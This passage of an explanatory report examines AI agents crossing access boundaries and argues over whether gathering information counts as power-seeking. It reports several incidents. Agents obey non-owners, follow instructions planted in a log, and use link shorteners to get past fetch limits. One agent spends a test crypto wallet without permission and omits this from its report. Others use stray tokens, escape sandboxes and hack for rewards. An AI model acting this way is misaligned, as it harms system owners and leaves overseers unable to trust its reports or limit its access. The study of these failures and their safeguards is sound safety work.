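In the cases about access and disclosure, agents revealed sensitive information and obeyed people who were not their owners, which led to access the owners had not intended. Some agents also reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. Other attempts failed, including one in which an agent that could have edited files directly used only the interface it was supposed to use.

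These cases differ from the one in Siren because the agents already had the access, and strangers persuaded them to use it on the strangers' behalf. Shapira and colleagues saw very little initiative from their agents, which usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously, although software faults may partly explain this. The researchers were looking for counterexamples, and one success was enough to demonstrate a weakness. Their eleven main case studies are therefore good evidence of what can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does.

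### Permitted actions outside the task

An agent can also go beyond its task while staying within its permissions. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) gives an example from shared supercomputers. A scientist who belongs to two projects asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. Text planted in a log by an attacker leads the agent to read project B's data as well. The scientist's account is allowed to read both projects, so the system records nothing unusual.

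Siren would miss this failure because the agent never leaves its sandbox. The failure is especially relevant to an agent with read-only access, which may be able to read far more than any one task requires. The system's log would look the same if the agent had read the extra files on its own initiative.

Existing benchmarks cover part of the problem. AgentDojo, which Shavit used to test his monitor, has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, but they concern email, banking, travel and office work. Li is developing TaskBound, a benchmark for scientific computing that will pair each task with an explicit policy on what the agent may access. It had produced no results by July 2026. Writing such policies may be difficult, because the scope of scientific work often changes as people learn more.

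### Incidents in evaluations and internal use

Agents have also crossed boundaries in tests that weren't designed to tempt them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of unwanted behaviour. In two of them, Claude tried to read more than the rules allowed. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some of the cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

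The same month, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* that an OpenAI research agent had spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. This is evidence that the agent used a means of payment it had access to. An operator counting such cases from agents' own reports would have missed this one.

Even a careful search of the records can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January 2026, involved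 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and was in another set of transcripts involving internet access, which Anthropic had overlooked.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring about serious intrusions. But dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because only about 2% of the transcripts were flagged and the total includes a huge number of exercises in which the model probably had no outside system to enter.

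### From a rate to a number of cases

To estimate how many cases to expect, an operator needs to know how often agents encounter tempting situations as well as how often they give in. Suppose that one task in 1,000 puts an agent within reach of access it should not use, and that the agent uses it 3% of the time. A million tasks would then produce about 30 cases:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 0.03 = 30

With Mythos 5's rate of 39%, the total would be 390. A small company that runs 10,000 tasks a year would encounter about ten tempting situations. If the rate were 3% and the situations were independent, it would have a 26% chance of at least one case. Most such companies would therefore see no cases in a given year and might conclude that their agents never do this.

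The sandbox tests support only the 3%. The figure of one task in 1,000 is an assumption, and it affects the estimate just as much. The estimate would be 300 cases if tempting situations arose in one task in 100, and three if they arose in one in 10,000. An operator can make these situations rarer by removing stray credentials and narrowing permissions. The 3% may also be too high for everyday work, since researchers designed the scenarios to make the bait attractive.

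Thirty is also an average, and the cases may be unevenly spread. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents joined the same intrusion after one of them shared what it had found. Agents that run on the same model and meet the same obstacle are likely to respond similarly, so an operator might see no cases for months and then dozens in a day.

Some cases are also more harmful than others. Most might involve reading a file the agent had no need to read, while one might delete a database. According to *Overview*, the Mythos Preview card argues that even rare misaligned actions have more severe consequences when the model is more capable. A falling rate doesn't necessarily mean less harm if agents are also becoming more capable and more numerous.

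### Whether suspicion of tests lowers the rates

Models might behave well in these scenarios because they recognise them as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines what Anthropic disclosed about this for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic looked at the model's internal activity during its automated behavioural audit, a large set of simulated conversations. It found that in 43% of the transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

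Cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. As a rough calculation, suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and never used outside material in those. Its overall rate of 3.1% would then imply a rate of about 5.4% in the other 57%, still far below Mythos 5's 39%. But if it had suspected a test in 90% of the scenarios, the rate in the rest would be 31%, and most of the apparent improvement could be due to the model suspecting it was being tested.

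The 43% comes from the audit, not the sandbox tests, so we can't use it to tell which of these is closer to the truth. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. However, XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they know they are being evaluated. The most direct way to find out is to suppress the model's internal signs of suspecting a test and run the test again, as Anthropic researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario.

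### The effect of instructions and production settings

Ordinary customers do not use models under these conditions, which supports a more optimistic reading. An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that AISI's tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", which is a fair description of a hacking test with the safeguards switched off. In OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face intrusion, production settings sharply reduced compromises of outside systems, which also supports this reading.

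Siren provides more detailed evidence, because Anthropic tested several safeguards on the same scenarios. The simplest was a few sentences added to the model's instructions. They named the type of sandbox and set out six rules, including one to stop and say so when the model needed something it had not been given. This made the six models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or lower, according to 杨.

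Giving the model a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. Without such a tool, a model that can't finish its task has to choose between exploiting the weakness and giving up. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were in a similar position.

Anthropic then combined the instructions and the reporting tool with auto mode, its automatic check on agents' actions. The models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models and from 25.8% to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Mythos 5 improved this much even though its developers had changed only the conditions in which it worked, not the model itself.

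If none of about 1,700 scenarios produced a case, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, even if the scenarios were independent. On the earlier assumptions, a rate of 0.2% would mean two cases in a million tasks instead of 30. The real uncertainty is larger, because the scenarios share 26 sandboxes and Anthropic used Siren to tune auto mode as well as to test it. Scenarios that nobody had used for tuning would be a stricter check.

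Operators can also weaken these safeguards without noticing. Instructions that tell an agent to search everywhere and give it full authority over a machine resemble those that made models in Siren more likely to look outside. Users often write this way because they want a thorough answer. Anthropic cautions that its results do not estimate real-world risk, and that even with clear instructions, operators still need to configure the sandbox correctly and fix its weaknesses.

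## Whether access to information counts as power

Anthropic's Siren test distinguishes an agent that looks outside its sandbox from one that misuses what it finds there. People who study power-seeking have to decide whether to make the same distinction. Power-seeking means acquiring or keeping the ability to achieve goals in ways that the people responsible for an agent did not intend. If information is part of that ability, an agent that reads far more than its task requires may already be seeking power. If it isn't, power-seeking begins only when the agent uses what it has read. Researchers have defined power in several ways, which differ on whether information is part of it.

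### Information as an instrumental goal

The idea that AI systems might seek power owes much to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while off, and it would try to acquire resources, which Omohundro lists as space, time, free energy and matter. He does not list information, though he expects such systems to study themselves closely so that they can improve without accidentally changing their goals.

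In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. He calls this instrumental convergence. The intermediate goals he discusses are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Under cognitive enhancement, he adds that agents will tend to value "many kinds of information" because it improves their decisions.

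Bostrom also explains why an agent might not want more information. Learning takes time and storage, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, comes closest to explicitly counting information as power. He describes power as something useful to many different agents, whatever their goals. He defines misaligned power-seeking as an AI system's active effort to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of a problem with its objectives. His examples include hacking, obtaining money, resisting shutdown and gaining unauthorised "sources of information".

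Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking with other kinds of misbehaviour. Suppose an AI system that runs an electrical grid is meant to supply two towns but, because of faulty objectives, supplies only one during storms. This may do a lot of harm, but the system isn't seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying that town. Carlsmith considers power-seeking more dangerous because a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows.

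### The value of information

None of these accounts measures how much power a piece of information provides. Decision theory has a standard measure of what information is worth to someone who must make a choice. As Bostrom explains, it is the difference between the expected result of the best decision made with the information and that of the best decision made without it:

Value of information = E[best expected payoff after seeing it] − best expected payoff without it

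The E stands for an average over everything the agent might learn, because the agent has to decide whether to look before it knows what it will find.

Suppose one of ten closed doors hides a prize worth 100. An agent that opens one door at random has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so its expected winnings are 10. If it first looks at a plan showing where the prize is, it will get 100, so looking at the plan is worth 90.

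An agent that can look at the plan but cannot open a door or tell anyone what it has seen gains nothing by looking. If it can advise a person who follows its advice half the time and otherwise picks a door at random, the person's expected winnings after the agent looks are 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. Without the plan, they are 10 whether or not the person follows the advice.

| What the agent can do | Expected prize without looking | Expected prize after looking | Value of looking |
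|---|---|---|---|
| Open one door | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advise someone who listens half the time | 10 | 55 | 45 |

If the person follows the advice with probability *q*, looking is worth 90*q*. In this example, information gives power in proportion to the agent's ability to use that information. The adviser is a simple oracle, so its power depends on how often people follow its advice.

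An agent may also benefit from looking before it has any route. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will later let the agent open a door, but the plan will be gone by then. Looking now is worth 0.2 × 90 = 18. If the plan will still be there, the agent loses nothing by waiting.

Bearer credentials complicate this because, unlike most other information, they can themselves give an agent access. Suppose the doors have a lock that accepts a code from anyone, and the plan includes the code. An agent that could enter codes but didn't know the right one would raise its expected payoff from 0 to 100 by reading the plan. Without the code, knowing where the prize is would have been worth nothing to it.

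Real agents can misjudge what information is worth. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) considers an agent that can listen for a tiger before choosing a door. A planning program with limited computing time tends to examine information-gathering actions like this too little, because they delay the reward and help only if the right steps follow. An agent might therefore read too little for its own purposes, as well as too much.

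### Why one formal measure of power leaves information out

The best-known mathematical definition of power in AI safety does not capture any of this. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent the world as a set of states, with actions that move the agent from one state to another, and they represent a goal as a reward function, *R*, that gives each state a number. The power of an agent in state *s* is then

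POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards for a particular goal. Later rewards count for less, according to the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* because the agent can't control where it starts. E is the average over many possible goals, and the fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale as the rewards.

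For example, suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, since that is the average reward of the only state available to it. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers. More options increase POWER because the agent is more likely to have a good one, whatever its goal is.

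The calculation assumes that the agent always takes the best action for the state it is in, so it never has to find out what that state is. In the example with ten doors, the prize's location would be part of the state. The best policy would open the right door immediately, so the agent would have the same POWER before and after looking at the plan. An agent in this model could also enter the correct password without ever having read it.

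Turner and colleagues assumed that the agent knows the full state, which is a standard simplification for studying how an agent's options affect its behaviour. But this assumption makes POWER a poor guide to read-only access. The formula measures how much an agent could do if it knew everything relevant, which is a useful upper limit, but it doesn't measure how much closer the agent gets to that limit by reading.

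### Empowerment and the ability to observe

Another measure, empowerment, includes observation in its definition. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a general motivation for animals and robots that have no specific task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open.

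Empowerment is the most information an agent could send from its actions to its own later observations. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) writes this, for an agent in a given situation, as

Empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*).

*A* is the agent's action, *S* is what its sensors register next, and *I* is how much *S* reveals about *A*, in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Suppose an agent has four buttons, each lighting a different lamp. If it can see the lamps, it has two bits of empowerment, because log₂ 4 = 2. If someone disconnects the buttons or covers the agent's camera, its empowerment is zero.

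An agent that watches a fixed video feed and cannot act therefore has zero empowerment, however much it learns. This fits the result for the agent that couldn't open any doors. Salge and colleagues also point out that empowerment does not reward exploration. An agent with a lot of control but little knowledge of its surroundings already scores well.

This formula gives a less intuitive result for an agent that chooses what to read. If the agent can open any one of eight different documents, it has three bits of empowerment because its choice determines what it sees next, even though it changes nothing outside itself. Other versions measure the agent's effect on the later state of the world instead of on its sensors. In *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), for example, empowerment is zero when every action leads to the same next state. By that standard, choosing a document gives the agent no empowerment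 unless the state includes what the agent has read.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) extends the measure to someone who observes the result of each action before choosing the next. The measure can't exceed the number of steps multiplied by log₂ of the number of available actions, so someone with four possible actions at each of ten steps can have at most 20 bits. Observation can help them get closer to that limit but can't raise it.

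### Power as a range of possible outcomes

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives the clearest reason to count information as power. He defines power as the ability to influence how likely various outcomes are. An agent has at least as much power in situation A as in situation B if it can bring about in A every set of probabilities that it could bring about in B. It has more power in A if it can also bring about others that it couldn't in B.

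In the example with the doors, an agent that may open a door or leave them all closed can set the chance of winning anywhere from 0 to 10% before it looks, and anywhere from 0 to 100% afterwards. The adviser's range also grows. Before it looks, its advice leaves the person with a 10% chance. Once it knows where the prize is, it can help by naming the right door, which raises the chance to 55%, or mislead by naming a wrong one, which lowers the chance to 5%.

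Tarsney shows that free information can never reduce an agent's range of options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have otherwise. He relates this to the statistician I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises its expected payoff. However, reading may leave the range unchanged, as it does for an agent that cannot act or communicate.

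In practice, reading takes time, and choosing one option often closes off another. Tarsney acknowledges that real choices seldom give an agent strictly more options, and he proves that no general ranking by power can order every pair of situations. For example, an agent may have to choose between reading a file and finishing before a deadline, and we can't tell from his definition which it will choose unless we know something about its goals.

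### The argument for counting information

The case for including information in threat models of power-seeking can be put in four premises:

1. An agent can turn information into access.
2. Nobody can take information back once the agent has read it.
3. Agents gather information before they commit any visible breach.
4. An agent's permissions may later expand, giving it new uses for what it already knows.

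If all four are true, someone who waits for an agent to misuse its access will notice too late, and should instead treat information gathering as an early form of power-seeking.

There is good evidence that agents can turn some information into access. The agent at PocketOS read a token and could then delete a database. But most of what an agent reads gives it no new access, and an assistant has to read a great deal to be useful. If every file an agent read counted as power, the category would cover all useful work and wouldn't help anyone decide what to investigate. An agent that checked 200 invoices for a duplicate would look more dangerous than one that read a single administrator's password.

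A partial answer is that power-seeking includes only gaining power that the agent's principals did not intend it to have. Everyone agrees that money is a form of power, but an agent that manages a budget isn't seeking power by accepting the budget it was given. The same exception can apply to access to invoices. It is harder to apply to information in general, because companies usually set a spending limit for an agent but rarely specify how much it may know. Information is also harder to measure than money, since the amount of text an agent has read is a poor guide to what it can do with that text.

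The premise that information can't be taken back is also only partly right. An operator can delete an agent's context and notes, and a service can cancel a password, as Hugging Face did. But while a company can replace a token in minutes, it would need much longer to redesign a network whose layout an agent has learned, and nobody can change the fact that an executive had an affair. If an agent has already passed the information on, deleting its own copy may achieve nothing.

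The timing at Hugging Face supports the third premise, because an agent obtained internal files hours before any agent ran a command on the company's servers. Anyone who noticed the reading would have had time to respond. But the uploaded dataset was already a breach, so this example shows that reading can come before the most serious damage, not that it always comes before the first violation.

Agents also read before almost everything harmless they do, so reading is a weak warning sign by itself. Suppose 10 of 100,000 tasks lead to a breach, and unusual reading comes before all 10. If 1% of the harmless tasks involve equally unusual reading, a monitor would flag about 1,010 tasks to find those 10. Staff could not keep investigating every flagged task closely, but they could still take quick steps, such as replacing an access token whenever an agent has seen it. This is worth doing even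 if the agent meant no harm.

An operator can review an agent's permissions whenever they expand. If an agent receives permission to send email, for example, its operator can start a new session so that the agent no longer has last week's documents in its context. This works only if the operator knows about the change and the agent has no other record of what it read. A review of permissions would also miss the kind of change Karp described, in which an agent gains authority because another program behaves differently.

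### Whether task-driven behaviour can be power-seeking

A broader objection is that the known incidents don't look like attempts to gain power. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face intrusion mainly to reward hacking, and Anthropic said most of the unwanted actions it found in monitoring were aimed at completing a user's task. On this view, the agents were acting to get a test score or a working database connection, and calling that power-seeking makes ordinary overreach sound like a plan to escape human control.

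Carlsmith's definition doesn't support such a sharp separation. In his account, an agent usually seeks power because it helps with something else. The grid system in his example would be seeking power if it hacked into computers to supply one town, even though its only goal was to provide electricity. An agent that collects credentials to improve its test score fits the same description, if the problem lies in its objective.

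That condition excludes some cases. Carlsmith distinguishes misaligned behaviour, which is competent but unintended, from simply failing to do what the designers wanted. The PocketOS agent made a factual mistake when it guessed wrong about what its deletion would affect. Its decision to use a token that nobody had given it is harder to classify. It may have pursued its task without enough regard for limits, or wrongly thought it was allowed to use whatever it found.

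The Hugging Face case fits the definition better. The agents pursued a passing score in a way the test's designers did not intend, many recognised that they were exceeding their instructions, and they gathered credentials that gave them further options. This can be both reward hacking and power-seeking. Carlsmith also says that not all misaligned power-seeking is especially harmful, so calling this case power-seeking doesn't imply that the agents were trying to take control from humans.

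The objection does show that the label is a poor guide to what an agent will do next. An agent that wants only a test score may stop once it has one, while an agent with a long-term goal may keep the credentials for later. Both may read the same files at first. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to see what the agent does with the credentials after the task, or have other evidence about its goals.

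### Whether confidentiality already covers it

Security specialists might say that this problem already falls under confidentiality, which they traditionally aim to protect along with integrity and availability. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts attackers' goals into the same three categories and places the extraction of private data under confidentiality. If existing rules already prevent agents from reading what they shouldn't, adding the same concern to a list of power-seeking behaviours may only create confusion.

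However, research on agent security has mostly treated the agent as an attacker's tool rather than as the adversary. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes the dominant threat model as an outsider with no special privileges who tries to make an agent leak data or act without authorisation. Of the 79 threat papers that stated the attacker's objective, 65.8% considered unauthorised actions and 46.8% considered data theft, with some considering both. A defence against instructions planted by an attacker may do little about an agent that looks for a password because its task has become difficult.

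Some work on permissions does consider the agent's own mistakes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 systems that let users control what their agents may do, and one of its categories is an agent that means no harm but can still make errors. Six of the systems came with no stated threat model. Security models usually separate the movement of data from the control of a program, but the review does not, because any data an agent reads may contain instructions that change its behaviour.

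Information that anyone is allowed to see can still give an agent power, because power depends on what the agent can do with it. Hugging Face users' credentials were in a public dataset, and the password to BrowseComp's answers was in public code. A rule against reading private data would not have applied in either case, but the agents could do more after reading the information.

### Philosophical doubts about instrumental convergence

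Even if information is a form of power, it doesn't follow that agents will try to get it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes between something being valuable for an agent to have and it being rational for the agent to pursue, which he thinks people often confuse. Gallow might find a billion dollars useful, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

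Carlsmith gives a similar example that points the other way. Most people won't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Reading seems closer to crossing the street, since an agent can usually open another file in seconds. That ease would make information one of the forms of power agents are most likely to pursue.

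Gallow would object that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't assume a cost is low without knowing what the agent wants. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Anything else it does delays the milk, so even a few seconds of reading would be a real cost to it.

To test instrumental convergence more generally, Gallow considers an agent with desires selected at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated choices, he finds that it is biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its current desires, and towards options that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement or resources.

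The bias towards later choices somewhat supports the idea that agents will gather information. Suppose an agent can take one particular prize now or wait and choose among four others. If it is equally likely to prefer any of the five, it will wait four times out of five. Reading a document can have a similar effect when it gives the agent several options for what to do next. But Gallow notes that plans with more later choices also tend to be less predictable, so the first bias he describes works against them. When a reader asked which bias would be stronger in a particular case, Gallow replied that he had no idea.

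He also describes a case in which a rational agent would give up resources to avoid information. The agent wants only paperclips. A perfect predictor has already examined the agent's program and given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would hand one back. Before deciding whether to hand one back, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction.

If the agent learns the prediction, it has no reason to hand back a paperclip. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent ends up with none. If the agent instead gives up 90 paperclips to remain ignorant, it will hand one back, because doing so is evidence that it has already received the 100. It ends up with 9. This reasoning applies to an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about the prediction and can't commit itself in advance. An agent that could stick to a plan would hand back one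 paperclip without giving up the 90.

The example doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that learning something has no effect beyond improving the agent's decisions. Bostrom similarly notes that the usual model assumes "agents are not transparent to other agents". An agent can benefit from not knowing something if others can predict its behaviour from what it knows.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree largely because they describe an agent's goals differently. In Tarsney's model, the agent cares only about final outcomes and can reach the same outcome by different routes, so free information can't make it worse off. Gallow allows the agent to care about the choice itself, so it might prefer not to know something. Gallow's assumption covers more possible minds, but Tarsney's seems closer to an agent that a company has trained to complete tasks.

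Other philosophers doubt that anyone has established instrumental convergence in a strong enough form to support predictions of catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that neither informal arguments nor theorems such as those of Turner and colleagues establish this. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin) argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal and examines whether any existing account is adequate. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes one of the items that Gallow accepts, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

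Defenders have replied in different ways. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid Gallow's criticism by deriving an incentive without assuming any distribution of possible goals. It concedes that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength, so the result is "an incentive, not a prediction". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that some traditional arguments may fail if we know nothing about an AI system's goals, and consider the question unsettled.

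These doubts matter most for predictions about future systems whose goals nobody knows, and less for a company that deploys an agent today, because the company knows what task it has assigned. If a token would help the agent finish that task, the company has reason to keep the token out of reach, whether or not agents with random goals would look for one. Experiments such as Siren can test how often agents look.

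### How benchmarks and threat models treat information

Researchers often measure power without counting information. MACHIAVELLI, for example, is a benchmark that tests how AI agents behave in text-based games with many opportunities to lie, steal or harm others. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), the benchmark's power score adds up gains in physical power, money, well-being and influence, averaged over several runs of a game.

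The benchmark lists spying separately from power, among 13 ethical violations that also include deception, stealing and trespassing. If an agent secretly reads a rival's letters, the benchmark marks it down for spying but raises its power score only if it later uses the letters to obtain something like money or influence. This avoids counting the same act twice and keeps the power score from rising every time a character learns something. But an agent could collect a lot of useful information and still end the game with a power score of zero.

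*Signals in the Noise* (2026), which considers how outsiders could use public information to detect a loss of control over AI, makes a similar distinction. Its "power-seeking agent" escapes its developer's control and accumulates computing power, labour, money, energy and physical infrastructure, but information is not on this list either. Yet its example begins with an agent inside a company's research systems recognising that an upcoming evaluation may lead to its modification or shutdown, and without this information the agent would have no reason to escape.

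The list makes sense for outside observers, who may see signs of a large purchase of computing power but cannot see which internal documents an agent has opened. A company can check its own access logs, so it would be a mistake for it to adopt the same list just because the list is convenient for outsiders.

AI companies now focus more on this earlier stage in their own tests. Siren, for example, counts attempts to reach outside a sandbox even when no misuse follows. It classifies them as boundary crossings, so no one has to decide whether they are power-seeking.

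### Narrower definitions

There are several options between counting all information as power and counting none. One is to count only information that grants access, such as a password or token. Another is to count information from sources the agent had no permission to use, which is one way to read Carlsmith's phrase about unauthorised sources. A third is to count any information beyond what the task requires, which applies the principle of least privilege to knowledge. These options give different results for cases described earlier.

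| What the agent read | Grants access | Broke an access rule | Exceeded the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token in an unrelated file at PocketOS | Yes | No | Yes |
| Users' credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset | Yes | No | Yes |
| Production secrets from Hugging Face's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A second project's data on a shared supercomputer | No | No | Yes |
| Emails about an executive's affair in the blackmail test | No | No | No |

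Counting only information that grants access is the easiest rule to apply. Software can recognise many credentials, and it is fairly clear what a working one allows its holder to do. The rule also excludes ordinary documents. But it would miss the supercomputer and blackmail cases, and it might miss a network diagram that shows an agent where to use a credential it already has.

The rule about access permissions covers only the production secrets. In the other cases, the system let the agent read the information because somebody had granted too much access or left a secret in the wrong place. A broader reading of "unauthorised", meaning anything the agent's principals would not have wanted it to read, would cover more cases but would make the rule hard to distinguish from the one about exceeding the task.

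That rule catches four of the five cases, but someone has to decide what each task requires. An agent looking for the cause of a software fault may have good reason to open a file that turns out to be irrelevant, and a strict limit would penalise it for investigating properly. Operators could set a limit for groups of similar tasks and look more closely when an agent far exceeds it.

None of the three rules applies to the emails, because overseeing email was the model's job. Someone assessing the risk would have to consider how the model could use what it read, as in the example with the doors.

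A workable policy could combine these rules. Operators would treat every live credential as power as soon as an agent reads it, since a service may accept it immediately. They would limit other reading to what the task plausibly requires. When the agent needs sensitive information, they would check which people and systems the agent can reach, and check again whenever someone adds a tool. This last step takes the most work, because a new email tool may change what the agent can do with everything it has already read.
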